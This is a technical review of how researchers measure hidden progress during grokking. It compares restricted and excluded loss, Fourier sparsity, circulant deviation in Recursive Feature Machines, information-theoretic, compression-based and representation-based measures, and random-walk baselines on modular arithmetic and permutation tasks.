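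In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues describe a version of excluded loss that doesn't require the list of key frequencies. It computes the loss with each of the 56 frequencies removed separately and takes the largest value. They report that its curves looked broadly similar, but do not show them. This version still requires knowing that Fourier frequencies are the right thing to remove.

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" also tracks the sum of squared weights and the Gini coefficient of the Fourier components of the embedding and output weights. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, so it is low when the components are similar in size and close to 1 when a few dominate. Both quantities can be computed without knowing the key frequencies.

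### Three phases

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases, followed by a stable period.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
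| Gini coefficient | Roughly flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

The middle phase is the most informative because the excluded loss rose while the training loss stayed the same. This means the network was still fitting the same examples but had come to rely on the key frequencies, which it didn't need at the start of the phase. The ordinary training and test curves don't show this change.

The researchers think that the general mechanism forms well before test performance improves, and that the sudden improvement comes when the network sheds its memorised answers. They think weight decay drives both changes. Their evidence for the shedding is less direct than for the mechanism, because none of their measures isolates the memorised part on unseen pairs. They infer it from the sharp drop in the sum of squared weights and the sharp rise in the Gini coefficient.

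The restricted loss isn't perfectly smooth either, since it bends at about the point where grokking begins. The other four runs went through the same phases in the same order. Memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times.

### An example with seven numbers

A smaller case shows how a gradual internal change can flip an answer suddenly. It is an illustration, not a result from the paper. Take p = 7 and suppose a network uses all three available frequencies with equal strength s. The logit for answer c is

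s × [cos(2πd/7) + cos(4πd/7) + cos(6πd/7)], where d = a + b − c

For the correct answer, d is 0 and all three cosines are 1, so the logit is 3s. For every wrong answer, the three cosines add up to −0.5, so the logit is −0.5s. The correct answer's logit is therefore 3.5s higher than each of the six wrong answers' logits, and the loss is log(1 + 6e^(−3.5s)), where log is the natural logarithm. This is the restricted loss, assuming the filter removes everything else.

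Now suppose that memorisation has the side effect of adding 3 to the logit of one wrong answer for one unseen pair. The network gets this pair wrong until 3.5s exceeds 3, at s = 0.857.

| Strength s | Restricted loss | Actual loss on this pair | Top-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.95 | 3.26 | Wrong |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 1.97 | Wrong |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.93 | Wrong |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.73 | Correct |
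| 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.32 | Correct |

The restricted loss doesn't change abruptly between s = 0.8 and s = 0.9, but test accuracy would jump from zero to 100 per cent in that interval if the interference were the same for every unseen pair. In a real network the interference varies between pairs, so accuracy would rise over a wider range of s.

The network's answer can also become correct while s stays constant. At s = 0.6 the correct answer leads by 2.1, so the network gets the pair right as soon as the interference drops below 2.1. This drop corresponds to cleanup, and it wouldn't change the restricted loss, because the filter has already removed the interference.

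The example explains the sudden change in accuracy but not the flat test loss in the real run. In the table, the actual loss on the pair falls about as steadily as the restricted loss. For the actual loss to stay at 3.26 while s rose from 0 to 0.4, the interference would have to grow from 3 to about 4.6.

### Other groups

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the same approach works beyond modular addition. They trained networks to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations that one can chain and undo. The rotations of a regular polygon form a group, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Addition modulo 113 is a special case, equivalent to combining the rotations of a regular polygon with 113 sides.

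The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose uses matrices instead of waves. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. In their account, the embedding stores the matrices for a and b, and the hidden layer multiplies them. For each possible answer c, the output layer then multiplies this product by the inverse of c's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, called the character, is largest when the result is the identity matrix, as it is for the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the character is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so each frequency w corresponds to one representation.

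In the main experiment, on rearrangements of five objects, the network used two representations. The sign representation records whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Together, their characters explained 84.8 per cent of the variance of the logits. Removing the standard part raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.23, but removing the sign part raised it only to 0.0006.

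Chughtai and colleagues defined restricted and excluded loss with these key representations in place of key frequencies, and found the same three phases, which partly overlapped. The network learned two representations, sign at around epoch 250 and standard at around epoch 50,000. In a separate run, test performance improved in two stages as the network learned different representations. The representations also varied across 50 runs on the same group, so here too the filter has to be fitted to each finished network.

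They repeated the analysis on seven groups with two architectures. Removing the key representations always badly hurt performance, but keeping only those representations sometimes hurt it too. For transformers on addition modulo 118, the test loss averaged about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the restricted loss 0.255. For modulo 113, the restricted loss was 0.021, again far above the test loss. A restricted loss of 0.255 is still much better than guessing, and since these are averages over four runs, one unusual run could account for most of the difference. But some of these networks evidently used components other than the key representations.

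### Blocks of permutations

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on rearrangements of five objects and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial one-dimensional case of a rearrangement's sign.

In this account, the neurons sort permutations into blocks called cosets, such as all the permutations that put the first object in fifth place. A typical neuron assigns one of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the first permutation, depending on its block, and does the same for the second. The two values cancel if and only if the combined permutation belongs to a particular block. The network can identify any of the 120 permutations from 25 such facts, each about whether a certain object is in a certain place.

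As a test, Stander and colleagues replaced each ReLU with an absolute value, which removes a source of noise in the coset mechanism. The loss went down, which the matrix account does not predict.

The two groups of researchers largely agree about what the logits look like. Stander and colleagues prove that a network that counts shared cosets will, under conditions they observed in their networks, produce logits that correlate with the characters of the matrix account. They consider most of the earlier evidence consistent with both accounts. If the coset account is correct, a restricted loss that keeps the key representations would still keep much of the right signal, but it would no longer be evidence that the network was developing matrix multiplication. The filter also fits the coset mechanism poorly, because most subgroups involve several representations at once, and circuits for the same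 subgroup sometimes used different representations in different runs.

Stander and colleagues devised a measure that adds up the variance of a neuron's values within each coset and divides the total by the neuron's overall variance. It is close to zero when the neuron is constant on every coset. For one neuron, it fell from 2.96 at step 100,000 to less than 0.00001 at step 130,000. If their account of the mechanism is right, this measure reflects it more closely than the restricted loss does, but it also changes more abruptly. In the run they plot, the median over all neurons stays near 1, then falls sharply as the test loss approaches a small value.

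### Clocks and pizzas

There is a similar dispute about modular addition itself. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses "clock" to mean the Fourier multiplication method that Nanda's group described. Zhong and colleagues found this method in an ordinary one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59. When they fixed the attention weights at a constant value, so that attention could no longer multiply, the network solved the task by a different method.

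They call this method the pizza. The network still places a and b on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between them. For a given answer, the midpoints of all the matching pairs lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily provide. The resulting logits are

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

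The second factor in the pizza formula is the clock's formula. The first depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle, and is close to zero when they are nearly opposite, because their midpoint is then near the centre and gives little information about direction. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance of the logits and the clock formula 75 per cent. The network was right on 32.8 per cent of pairs with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

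We can calculate from the formula, without running an experiment, how the restricted loss would behave on an ideal pizza network. The filter keeps terms including cos(w(a+b−c)) but removes the extra terms created by the varying first factor, so it replaces that factor with its average, 2/π or about 0.64. This keeps about 81 per cent of the variance of the logits, so the measure would still respond as the waves grew. But it would overstate the network's performance. For p = 59, frequency 1 and a pair 29 apart, the true factor is 0.027, and filtering makes the signal about 24 times as strong. A single-circle network that fails on such pairs would appear to solve them.

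The clock and pizza methods aren't sharply separate. Zhong and colleagues varied the share of ordinary attention from none to all, and networks switched from pizza to clock as the share increased, with wider networks switching at a higher share. Some networks appeared to combine the two methods, and many others used neither. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers they trained, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The rest had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study. It is not clear in advance what a restricted loss should keep for such networks.

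### A proposed common algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, each narrows the answer to a coset, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

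A prime modulus such as 113 has no exact cosets of this kind. However, a neuron tuned to one frequency is active on a set of numbers that lie close together when the circle is rearranged to suit that frequency. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets. Several frequencies give several overlapping sets, and the correct answer is the one that fits them all. McCracken and colleagues prove that choosing a number of random frequencies proportional to log p is enough to separate the correct answer from the others by a reasonable margin. For p = 113, their inequality guarantees with 90 per cent probability that six frequencies put the correct answer at least 0.6 ahead of every other, if each wave has strength 1. This is close to the three to five frequencies that Nanda's group found in practice.

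Their evidence covers more networks than the earlier studies, with one to four layers and both prime and composite moduli. First-layer neurons nearly always fitted the single-frequency description, in both clock and pizza networks. In networks without attention, they could replace neurons in every layer with sums of simple waves and keep 100 per cent accuracy. In transformers, later layers also needed waves in a + b. The proposed template, in which neurons pick out approximate cosets at a few frequencies, is loose because it leaves open how the weights do this, which is where the clock and pizza accounts differ. The template may also cover groups other than modular addition and permutations, but this is so far a conjecture.

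Of the later accounts, McCracken and colleagues' is probably the most favourable to restricted and excluded loss. It models the logits as a sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over a few frequencies, exactly the form that Nanda's filters assume. The measures can therefore still apply if the explanation of the hidden layer changes, provided the logits keep that form, but they can't distinguish which of the competing mechanisms is forming.

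The number of key frequencies depends on the architecture. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns all the available frequencies. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces them to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Because the first kind of network learns every frequency, a researcher could write down the filter for its restricted loss before training began. For p = 113, the filter would keep all 56 frequencies, or 225 of the 12,769 terms.

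## Can progress be measured without knowing the finished network?

Researchers can compute several progress measures during training. But the ones with the best evidence of changing before test performance mostly depend on knowing what kind of solution training will produce.

Restricted and excluded loss require the most knowledge of the finished network, because they use key frequencies taken from the final weights of the same run. The Gini coefficient of the Fourier components requires knowing only the general form of the solution, so one can compute it during a new run. The Fourier gap for sparse parity comes from the structure of the task. The sum of squared weights requires no knowledge of the task or its solution, so one could apply it to any network.

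### Recursive Feature Machines

The clearest case of internal structure improving while the usual scores stay flat comes from a system that isn't a neural network. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs) on modular arithmetic. An RFM is built around a kernel machine, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with every training example and giving more influence to the more similar ones. The similarity formula, called the kernel, contains a feature matrix M that determines how much each part of the input counts.

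The inputs are strings of zeros and ones. For p = 3, the pair (1, 2) becomes 010 001 and the answer 0 becomes 100. With p = 61, each input has 122 entries and M is a 122 × 122 matrix. The RFM repeats three steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data with the current M, which starts as the identity matrix. This means solving a system of linear equations, and the fit is exact.
2. Compute the average gradient outer product (AGOP) of the fitted predictor. For a predictor f with one output, the entry in row i and column j is the average over the training examples of (∂f/∂xᵢ) × (∂f/∂xⱼ). With several outputs, the products are added up.
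3. Use the square root of the AGOP as the new M, which changes the similarities, and return to step 1.

If the predictor were f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁, the only non-zero entry of the average gradient outer product (AGOP) would be a 4 in the top left corner, and the next kernel would not depend on x₂. The gradients here describe how the output changes with the input, and the method does not use gradient descent on weights.

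Training loss is zero and training accuracy is 100 per cent at every iteration, so a better fit to the training data can't explain later improvement on the test data. This is hard to arrange in a neural network, which learns only when its training loss is non-zero.

One of the two kernels that Mallinar and colleagues used is quadratic, with similarity (xᵀMx′)². In the first iteration, M is the identity, so two different pairs have a similarity of 1 if they share a number in the same position and 0 if they don't. But pairs that share only one number, such as (a, b) and (a, b′), must have different sums. The first iteration fails because every training example with nonzero similarity to an unseen pair has the wrong answer for it.

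### Circulant deviation and AGOP alignment

After training on addition, the feature matrix has a striped pattern. Two of its four blocks link the entries for a with the entries for b, and these two are close to circulant. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, so all the entries on a wrapped diagonal are equal.

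For multiplication and division, the stripes appear only after the rows and columns are reordered. Modulo 5, the successive powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. Listing the numbers in this order turns multiplication into addition of exponents. For example, 2 × 4 = 2¹ × 2² = 2³, which is 3 modulo 5. Mallinar and colleagues point out that nobody would easily spot the stripes in the original matrix without knowing this algebra.

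Their first measure, circulant deviation, applies to one linking block A:

D(A) = (sum of squared differences between each entry and the mean of its wrapped diagonal) / (sum of squared entries)

The block with rows (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) is circulant, so its deviation is 0. Changing the top left entry to 4 raises the deviation to 6/57, or about 0.11. A low deviation doesn't guarantee that the network solves the task, because a block whose entries are all the same also has a deviation of 0 but contains no information about the sum. Mallinar and colleagues exclude such blocks from their description of the solution, but the formula doesn't distinguish them from other circulant blocks.

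Computing circulant deviation requires knowing the form of the solution, but not the particular values on the diagonals. A researcher who has seen one solved run can therefore compute it while the next one trains.

AGOP alignment, the second measure, is the cosine similarity between the current AGOP and the one at the end of training. To compute it, one multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the matrices' overall sizes. Unlike the first measure, it doesn't require knowing what the final features look like, and for multiplication it needs no reordering. But it does require the finished model, and it equals 1 at the end of every run by construction, even if the run fails.

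### Eight iterations without improvement

Mallinar and colleagues ran RFMs with the quadratic kernel for 30 iterations on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. For about the first eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed high and roughly constant. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100 per cent. Circulant deviation and AGOP alignment improved from the start, at first nearly linearly.

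They also checked whether there was gradual progress that the loss didn't show. The loss is a squared error averaged over 61 outputs, only one of which should be 1 for any given input, so a steady improvement in that output could be lost in the average. But the loss on the correct output alone followed the same curve as the total, staying flat and then falling sharply.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison with accuracy alone. It also shows that, for these runs, the abruptness doesn't come only from scoring answers as right or wrong. Mallinar and colleagues argue that a general explanation of grokking can't depend on anything specific to neural networks, such as the size of their weights. That follows only if grokking has the same cause in neural networks and RFMs. The RFM results show that weight decay isn't necessary for every case of late generalisation, but it could still be the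 cause in particular networks.

### Random circulant features

To test whether circulant structure matters, Mallinar and colleagues built it in by hand. They drew 61 random numbers between 0 and 1 for the first column of a block, shifted it cyclically to fill in the rest, and used the resulting matrix to transform the inputs. They then trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on the transformed data, with no feature learning. It generalised on both addition and multiplication, and did better than RFMs that learned their features.

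The numbers on the diagonals were random, so the benefit must come from the circulant pattern and not from particular values. A short calculation with the quadratic kernel suggests why the pattern helps. Leave out the two blocks that don't link a with b, and let c(d) be the value on diagonal d. The similarity between (a, b) and (a′, b′) is then

[c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b)]²

with the differences taken modulo p. The two terms use the same diagonal exactly when a + b = a′ + b′. Modulo 5, (1, 2) and (4, 4) both sum to 3, and both terms are c(2). For (1, 2) and (0, 4), whose sums differ, the terms are c(2) and c(3). If the values of c are random with mean zero, the average similarity is twice as high for pairs with the same answer as for pairs with different answers. The kernel then has something to generalise from.

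In another experiment, on addition modulo 97, Mallinar and colleagues took the feature matrix from each RFM iteration, replaced its linking blocks with exact circulants built from their first column, and refitted the kernel machine. This lowered the test loss and led to earlier generalisation. The intermediate matrices therefore already contained useful structure that the unmodified RFM could not yet exploit.

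These interventions give circulant deviation better causal support than most progress measures have, because they show that a fully circulant block is enough for these kernels to generalise. They don't show that halving the deviation brings a learner halfway to generalising, or that the RFM's updates must reduce the deviation.

Mallinar and colleagues prove that circulant features can produce the Fourier multiplication algorithm. Their theorem covers a quadratic kernel with a specified circulant matrix for each possible answer, trained on all p² pairs. Circulant matrices become diagonal under the Fourier transform, so the kernel can work with waves without computing them explicitly. In practice, an RFM uses one matrix for all answers and is trained on only some of the pairs. The theorem therefore explains how the finished features could work, but not why training produces them.

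### The same measures in neural networks

Mallinar and colleagues then trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on half of the table modulo 61, using AdamW and a quadratic activation. The networks' features also became circulant. For 5 to 10 epochs, both measures improved while test loss stayed high and did not improve.

The lead was less consistent than in RFMs. AGOP alignment rose almost linearly from the start for all four operations. Circulant deviation improved early for multiplication and division, but later for addition and subtraction. Even within this one family of tasks, when progress appears to begin can depend on the measure.

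Random circulant features helped networks too. With 17.5 per cent of the table as training data, networks trained on transformed inputs reached 100 per cent test accuracy within several hundred epochs, with little delay between fitting and generalising. Networks trained on the original inputs had still not reached that accuracy after 3,000 epochs.

### Can the task alone suggest a measure?

Mallinar and colleagues call both of their measures a posteriori. AGOP alignment requires a trained model, and circulant deviation requires an understanding of what such a model does. They also classify the Fourier gap as a posteriori. Their classification is stricter than the one used so far, which counts the gap as a priori, but tracking the gap during training does require the hidden coordinates.

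The structure of a task can also suggest the wrong measure. Mallinar and colleagues construct a solution to modular addition that depends on only four directions in the input, the cosine and sine for each of the two numbers, but they report that neither their RFMs nor their networks learn low-dimensional features of this kind. Someone reasoning from the task alone might have expected training to concentrate the features in a few directions, and used that concentration as a progress measure.

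### Weight norm and sparsity

The simplest general-purpose measure is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, which requires no data. In the main modular-addition run of Nanda's group, its sharp fall came during cleanup, so it gave little warning of the transition. The weight movement that Barak's group plotted for sparse parity also requires no data, only a copy of the starting weights.

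The weight norm can also rise during grokking, so a falling norm is not a necessary sign of progress. In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. In the standard set-up, the norm fell as the network grokked. Golechha then subtracted a tiny multiple of the squared norm from the loss to reward larger weights, and the network still grokked while its norm kept rising. *Two Speeds of Learning* cites a similar result by Kumar and colleagues, who trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and saw the norm increase during generalisation.

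Fourier sparsity has a better record on timing, but it isn't really a general-purpose measure, because it requires knowing that waves are the right components to examine. It can be measured with the Gini coefficient or the inverse participation ratio, both of which rise when a few components dominate. According to Mallinar and colleagues, earlier studies of modular addition and multiplication found that these measures rise before test loss and accuracy improve. In Nanda's main run, though, the sharpest rise came during cleanup.

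Golechha proposed three measures that don't assume Fourier structure:

- Activation sparsity is the share of neuron outputs below a chosen threshold, averaged over the training examples.
- Absolute weight entropy is −Σ|w| log|w|, summed over the weights of a layer.
- Approximate local circuit complexity is the change in the network's output probabilities when a random 10 per cent of a layer's weights are set to zero. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

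Activation sparsity levelled off just before the MNIST network began to generalise, so it may give advance notice. But this is hard to recognise as it happens, because sparsity might start rising again. Weight entropy didn't change during the plateau and fell sharply when the network generalised. Local circuit complexity is meant to be low when the network's answers are robust to damage, which Golechha associates with generalisation.

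The weight entropy fell both in the run with a shrinking norm and in the run with a growing one. Golechha takes this as evidence that the weights become more concentrated, but the measure can also fall in either run simply because the weights change in scale. The weights don't add up to 1, so the measure isn't an entropy in the usual sense. A weight's contribution is highest when its size is about 0.37. It drops from 0.23 to 0.15 if a weight shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05, and from 0.35 to −1.39 if a weight grows from 0.5 to 2.

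Golechha also applied the three measures to a network that classifies film reviews, with limited results, and concluded that they can help predict generalisation. These are observations of finished runs, though, rather than forecasts.

The large starting weights in the MNIST experiments may be a further problem. *Two Speeds of Learning* examines a very similar setup, with 1,000 training images and starting weights six times their usual size, and finds that the network's internal representations get worse during the plateau. The network's final test accuracy was only about 80 per cent, against almost 98 per cent for a standard non-neural classifier, although that comparison is probably unfair if the classifier had the full 60,000 images. Restoring ordinary starting weights and using more data removed the delay. Golechha's starting weights were eight times their usual size, so the three measures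 may well partly track recovery from a bad start.

### Synergy and redundancy

A group of neurons can contain information that none of its members contains separately. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, tried to measure this with a quantity called O-information. For n variables Z it is

Ω = (n − 2)H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)]

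where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. A positive value means the variables mostly duplicate one another (redundancy). A negative value means they mostly carry information jointly (synergy). Three copies of one coin toss give Ω = 1. If the third variable instead records whether two independent tosses differ, any two of the three variables look unrelated, but together they determine each other, and Ω = −1.

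Clauw and colleagues trained networks with 250 hidden neurons on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 97. Searching every subset of 250 neurons is impossible, so they grouped the neurons into ten clusters and searched the roughly 1,000 subsets of clusters. They took the most negative value as the synergy and the most positive as the redundancy.

With weight decay of 0.1, synergy rose early, dropped, and rose again before the network generalised. It then fell as test accuracy improved. With weight decay of 2, the dip disappeared and the network generalised sooner. Synergy thus changes before test accuracy does, but not steadily in one direction. A researcher who saw synergy fall would need to know whether this was the dip during the plateau or the decline that accompanies generalisation.

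Networks with weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never grokked. Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy could predict whether a network will grok, but say this needs to be checked with more models and statistical tests. They tested for a causal link by training only the high-synergy neurons, with the others set to zero. For weight decay of 2, this smaller network grokked in fewer epochs than the original. But in the networks that went straight to generalisation, the contrast between these neurons and the rest was not large, so the result doesn't establish synergy as the cause.

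### Compressed size and local geometry

A lookup table needs a longer description than a rule, so the length of a network's description might show which of the two it has learned. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues base a measure on this idea in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. They simplify the weights as much as they can, by rounding them and approximating the weight matrices with simpler ones, while keeping the training loss within a fixed tolerance of its original value. They then compress the result with gzip and record the file size.

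The simplification is essential because raw weights contain a great deal of randomness from their starting values and from training. Without it, the file size would be over ten times as large and almost flat throughout training. After simplification, the size rises as the network memorises the data and falls as the network generalises. In networks without regularisation, which never grokked, the size stays high.

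DeMoss and colleagues justify the measure with theorems that bound test error by training error plus a term for complexity. A smaller file therefore lowers the upper bound on test error, but the error itself need not fall, and the theorems don't imply that training will make the file smaller. The reported fall in file size also coincides with generalisation and doesn't clearly precede it. The measure's main advantage is that it can be computed without test data.

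The local learning coefficient is also meant to capture simplicity, by measuring how much freedom the weights have near a given solution. In simple cases, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, and λ is the coefficient. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², with w₂ free to vary over a fixed range, the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. A lower coefficient means that fewer aspects of the weights have to be exactly right.

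For real networks, researchers have to estimate this by sampling. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) does so for a network trained on addition modulo 53, with checkpoints every 250 steps. The procedure takes noisy gradient steps around each checkpoint while a penalty keeps the weights close to it. The settings came from a 5 × 5 grid search, so the measure can require substantial tuning even though it doesn't depend on knowledge of the task.

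In informal experiments on modular addition, the estimated coefficient closely followed the test loss, even though it was computed on training data. But the ordinary weight norm gave a very similar curve, so these runs don't show that the more elaborate measure adds anything. The theory behind the coefficient relates it to generalisation error for Bayesian learning, which averages over many weight settings, whereas gradient descent trains a single network.

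A simpler geometric measure counts the directions in which a network's internal vectors vary around a typical point. *Less is More* (2025) tracks this local dimension on the training data for addition modulo 197, with training sets from 10 to 50 per cent of the addition table. The dimension rose over the first few thousand steps in every run, then dropped markedly only in the runs that grokked. The drop is useful for identifying those runs, though it doesn't indicate how long generalisation will take.

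### Separating the representation from the readout

*Two Speeds of Learning*, from May 2026, divides a network into two parts. The layers before the last one turn an input into a list of numbers, called the representation. The last layer, called the readout, turns the representation into scores for the possible answers. Progress in the representation might not affect test accuracy at first if the readout fits the training examples too closely.

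The main measure of the representation is its critical dimension. To find it, the researchers group the representations by correct answer and project them onto a random space with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary can still separate two groups at least half the time. A low value means the groups are easy to separate from many directions, not only from one carefully chosen one.

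They tested this on modular addition, composition of permutations and sparse parity, using both transformers and simpler networks. Critical dimension fell gradually. On the training data, 20 to 80 per cent of the total fall came before test accuracy began to rise, compared with 5 to 50 per cent on the test data. The test figures are more informative, since the training groups could separate just because the network is memorising their labels. The experiments also compare critical dimension with accuracy, an easier baseline than the flat test loss in the RFM experiments. Only one of the three sparse-parity transformer runs clearly grokked.

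One way to measure the readout is to freeze the representation and train a new readout with strong weight decay. If the new readout does much better than the existing one, the representation already contains information that the network isn't using properly. Another way is to measure how well the similarities between representations match the labels. The match was better on training data than on test data, and the gap was usually widest after the network had fitted its training data but before it began to generalise. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

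These measures require labels, but no knowledge of the algorithm. The researchers concede that the measures are harder to interpret in terms of the task than ones such as restricted loss, and consider this a natural drawback of making them general. A fall in critical dimension shows that the answers are becoming easier to separate, but not whether the network is learning the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or something else. Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a number that varies continuously as a mechanism forms, and a general-purpose measure can do this without identifying the mechanism.

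The theoretical support is also limited. The cited theorem applies to a simplified two-layer network when the amount of data, the input size and the width all grow together. In that setting, better separability corresponds to higher accuracy, and a higher learning rate improves both. The theorem doesn't show that critical dimension must keep falling through a plateau.

*Two Speeds of Learning* also discusses local complexity, Humayun and colleagues' measure of how densely a network divides its input space into regions where it behaves linearly. Local complexity falls, rises and falls again in grokking runs. It applies only to networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU.

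| Measure | What it requires | Timing relative to test performance | Justification offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | Key frequencies from this run's final weights | Before | Analysis and ablation of the finished network |
| AGOP alignment | This run's final features | Before | Similarity to features that generalise |
| Circulant deviation | Form of the solution | Before, though later for addition and subtraction in networks | Random circulant features are enough to generalise |
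| Fourier sparsity | Form of the solution | Starts before; sharpest change during cleanup | Trained networks rely on a few frequencies |
| Fourier gap | Structure of the task, plus the hidden coordinates | Present from the start | Proof that the first gradient contains a signal |
| Critical dimension | Labels | Partly before accuracy rises | Theorem for a simplified network |
| Local dimension | Training data | Falls in runs that grok | Observed difference between runs |
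| Weight norm | Nothing specific | Usually falls with it, but can rise | Weight decay favours small weights |
| Activation sparsity | Training data and a threshold | Levels off just before | Association between sparsity and generalisation |
| Weight entropy | Nothing specific | With it | Concentrated weights should be more robust |
| Local circuit complexity | Data and a choice of layer | Low with generalisation; no clear lead | Robustness to damaged weights |
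| Synergy | Neuron outputs and a clustering method | Rises before, but not steadily | Neurons combine into a general solution |
| Compressed size | Training data and a tolerance | With it | Bounds on test error |
| Local learning coefficient | Training data and sampling settings | With it, in informal runs | Theory of Bayesian learning |

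## Does a smooth rise show that the network is getting closer to generalising?

A smooth rise is weak evidence if the researcher chose the measure by looking at the finished network. A quantity that is low at the start of training and high at the end has to rise in between, regardless of why training ended there. AGOP alignment is the extreme case because it reaches 1 at the end of every run.

Choosing key frequencies from the final weights has a milder version of the same effect. If the strengths of 56 frequencies start at zero and drift up or down at random, and a researcher picks the five that end highest, each of the five will on average have risen in a straight line. One that ends at 10 will have been at about 2.5 after a quarter of the run and 5 after half, although nothing was pushing it upwards. This fully affects a measure that just adds up the sizes of the key frequencies. It affects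 restricted loss less, because growth in a key frequency lowers the loss only if the wave favours the right answers.

### A random walk also approaches its endpoint

The same problem affects similarity to the final weights. The derivation below is a thought experiment and doesn't come from the grokking literature. Suppose the weights start at the origin and take T steps of length 1, each in a random direction, in a space with a very large number of dimensions. Let x_t be their position after t steps. Two random directions in such a space are almost at right angles, which gives the result in three steps:

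1. The squared distance from the origin after t steps is about t, because the steps barely overlap. So the length of x_t is about √t, and the length of the endpoint x_T is about √T.
2. The endpoint is x_t plus the remaining steps, which are nearly perpendicular to x_t. The dot product of x_t and x_T is therefore about t.
3. Dividing by both lengths gives a cosine similarity of t / (√t × √T) = √(t/T).

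The similarity is 0.1 after one per cent of the walk, 0.5 after a quarter and 0.71 after half. In 10,000 dimensions a single walk would typically stay within about 0.01 of this curve, so its plot would look like smooth progress towards a goal. Networks don't start at the origin, but the formula still applies if you subtract the starting weights.

The score also depends on when the walk stops. Step 1,000 scores 0.5 if the walk ends at step 4,000 and 0.32 if it ends at step 10,000, although the walk at step 1,000 is the same in both cases.

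### Published baselines

The closest published calculation is by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the next, and so on. They showed that for a long random walk in very many dimensions, the k-th direction accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first direction accounts for about 61 per cent, and the walk's position along it traces half a cosine wave, so plots of the walk seem to show orderly movement in one main direction. For two image classifiers, they found that the variances resembled those of a random walk with drift.

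Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, applied a random-walk baseline to small transformers trained on arithmetic modulo 97. The first direction accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variance in the attention weights over training, which was 5 to 20 standard deviations above the figure for random walks. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports 90 to 97 per cent for other grokking runs. The same control gave a weaker result in *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on token compression in language models, where trajectories in the smaller models occupied only slightly fewer dimensions than random walks with the same step sizes.

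Xu's trajectories were thus more directed than chance, but their direction may have nothing to do with generalising. Weight decay alone moves the weights in a straight line towards zero, and walks with random directions don't include this movement. At Xu's settings, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1 per cent per step. If gradients did nothing to maintain the weights, each would shrink to 5.5 per cent of its starting value after 2,900 steps, about when the addition networks grokked. Weight decay probably isn't the whole explanation, because networks without it also had moderately high figures.

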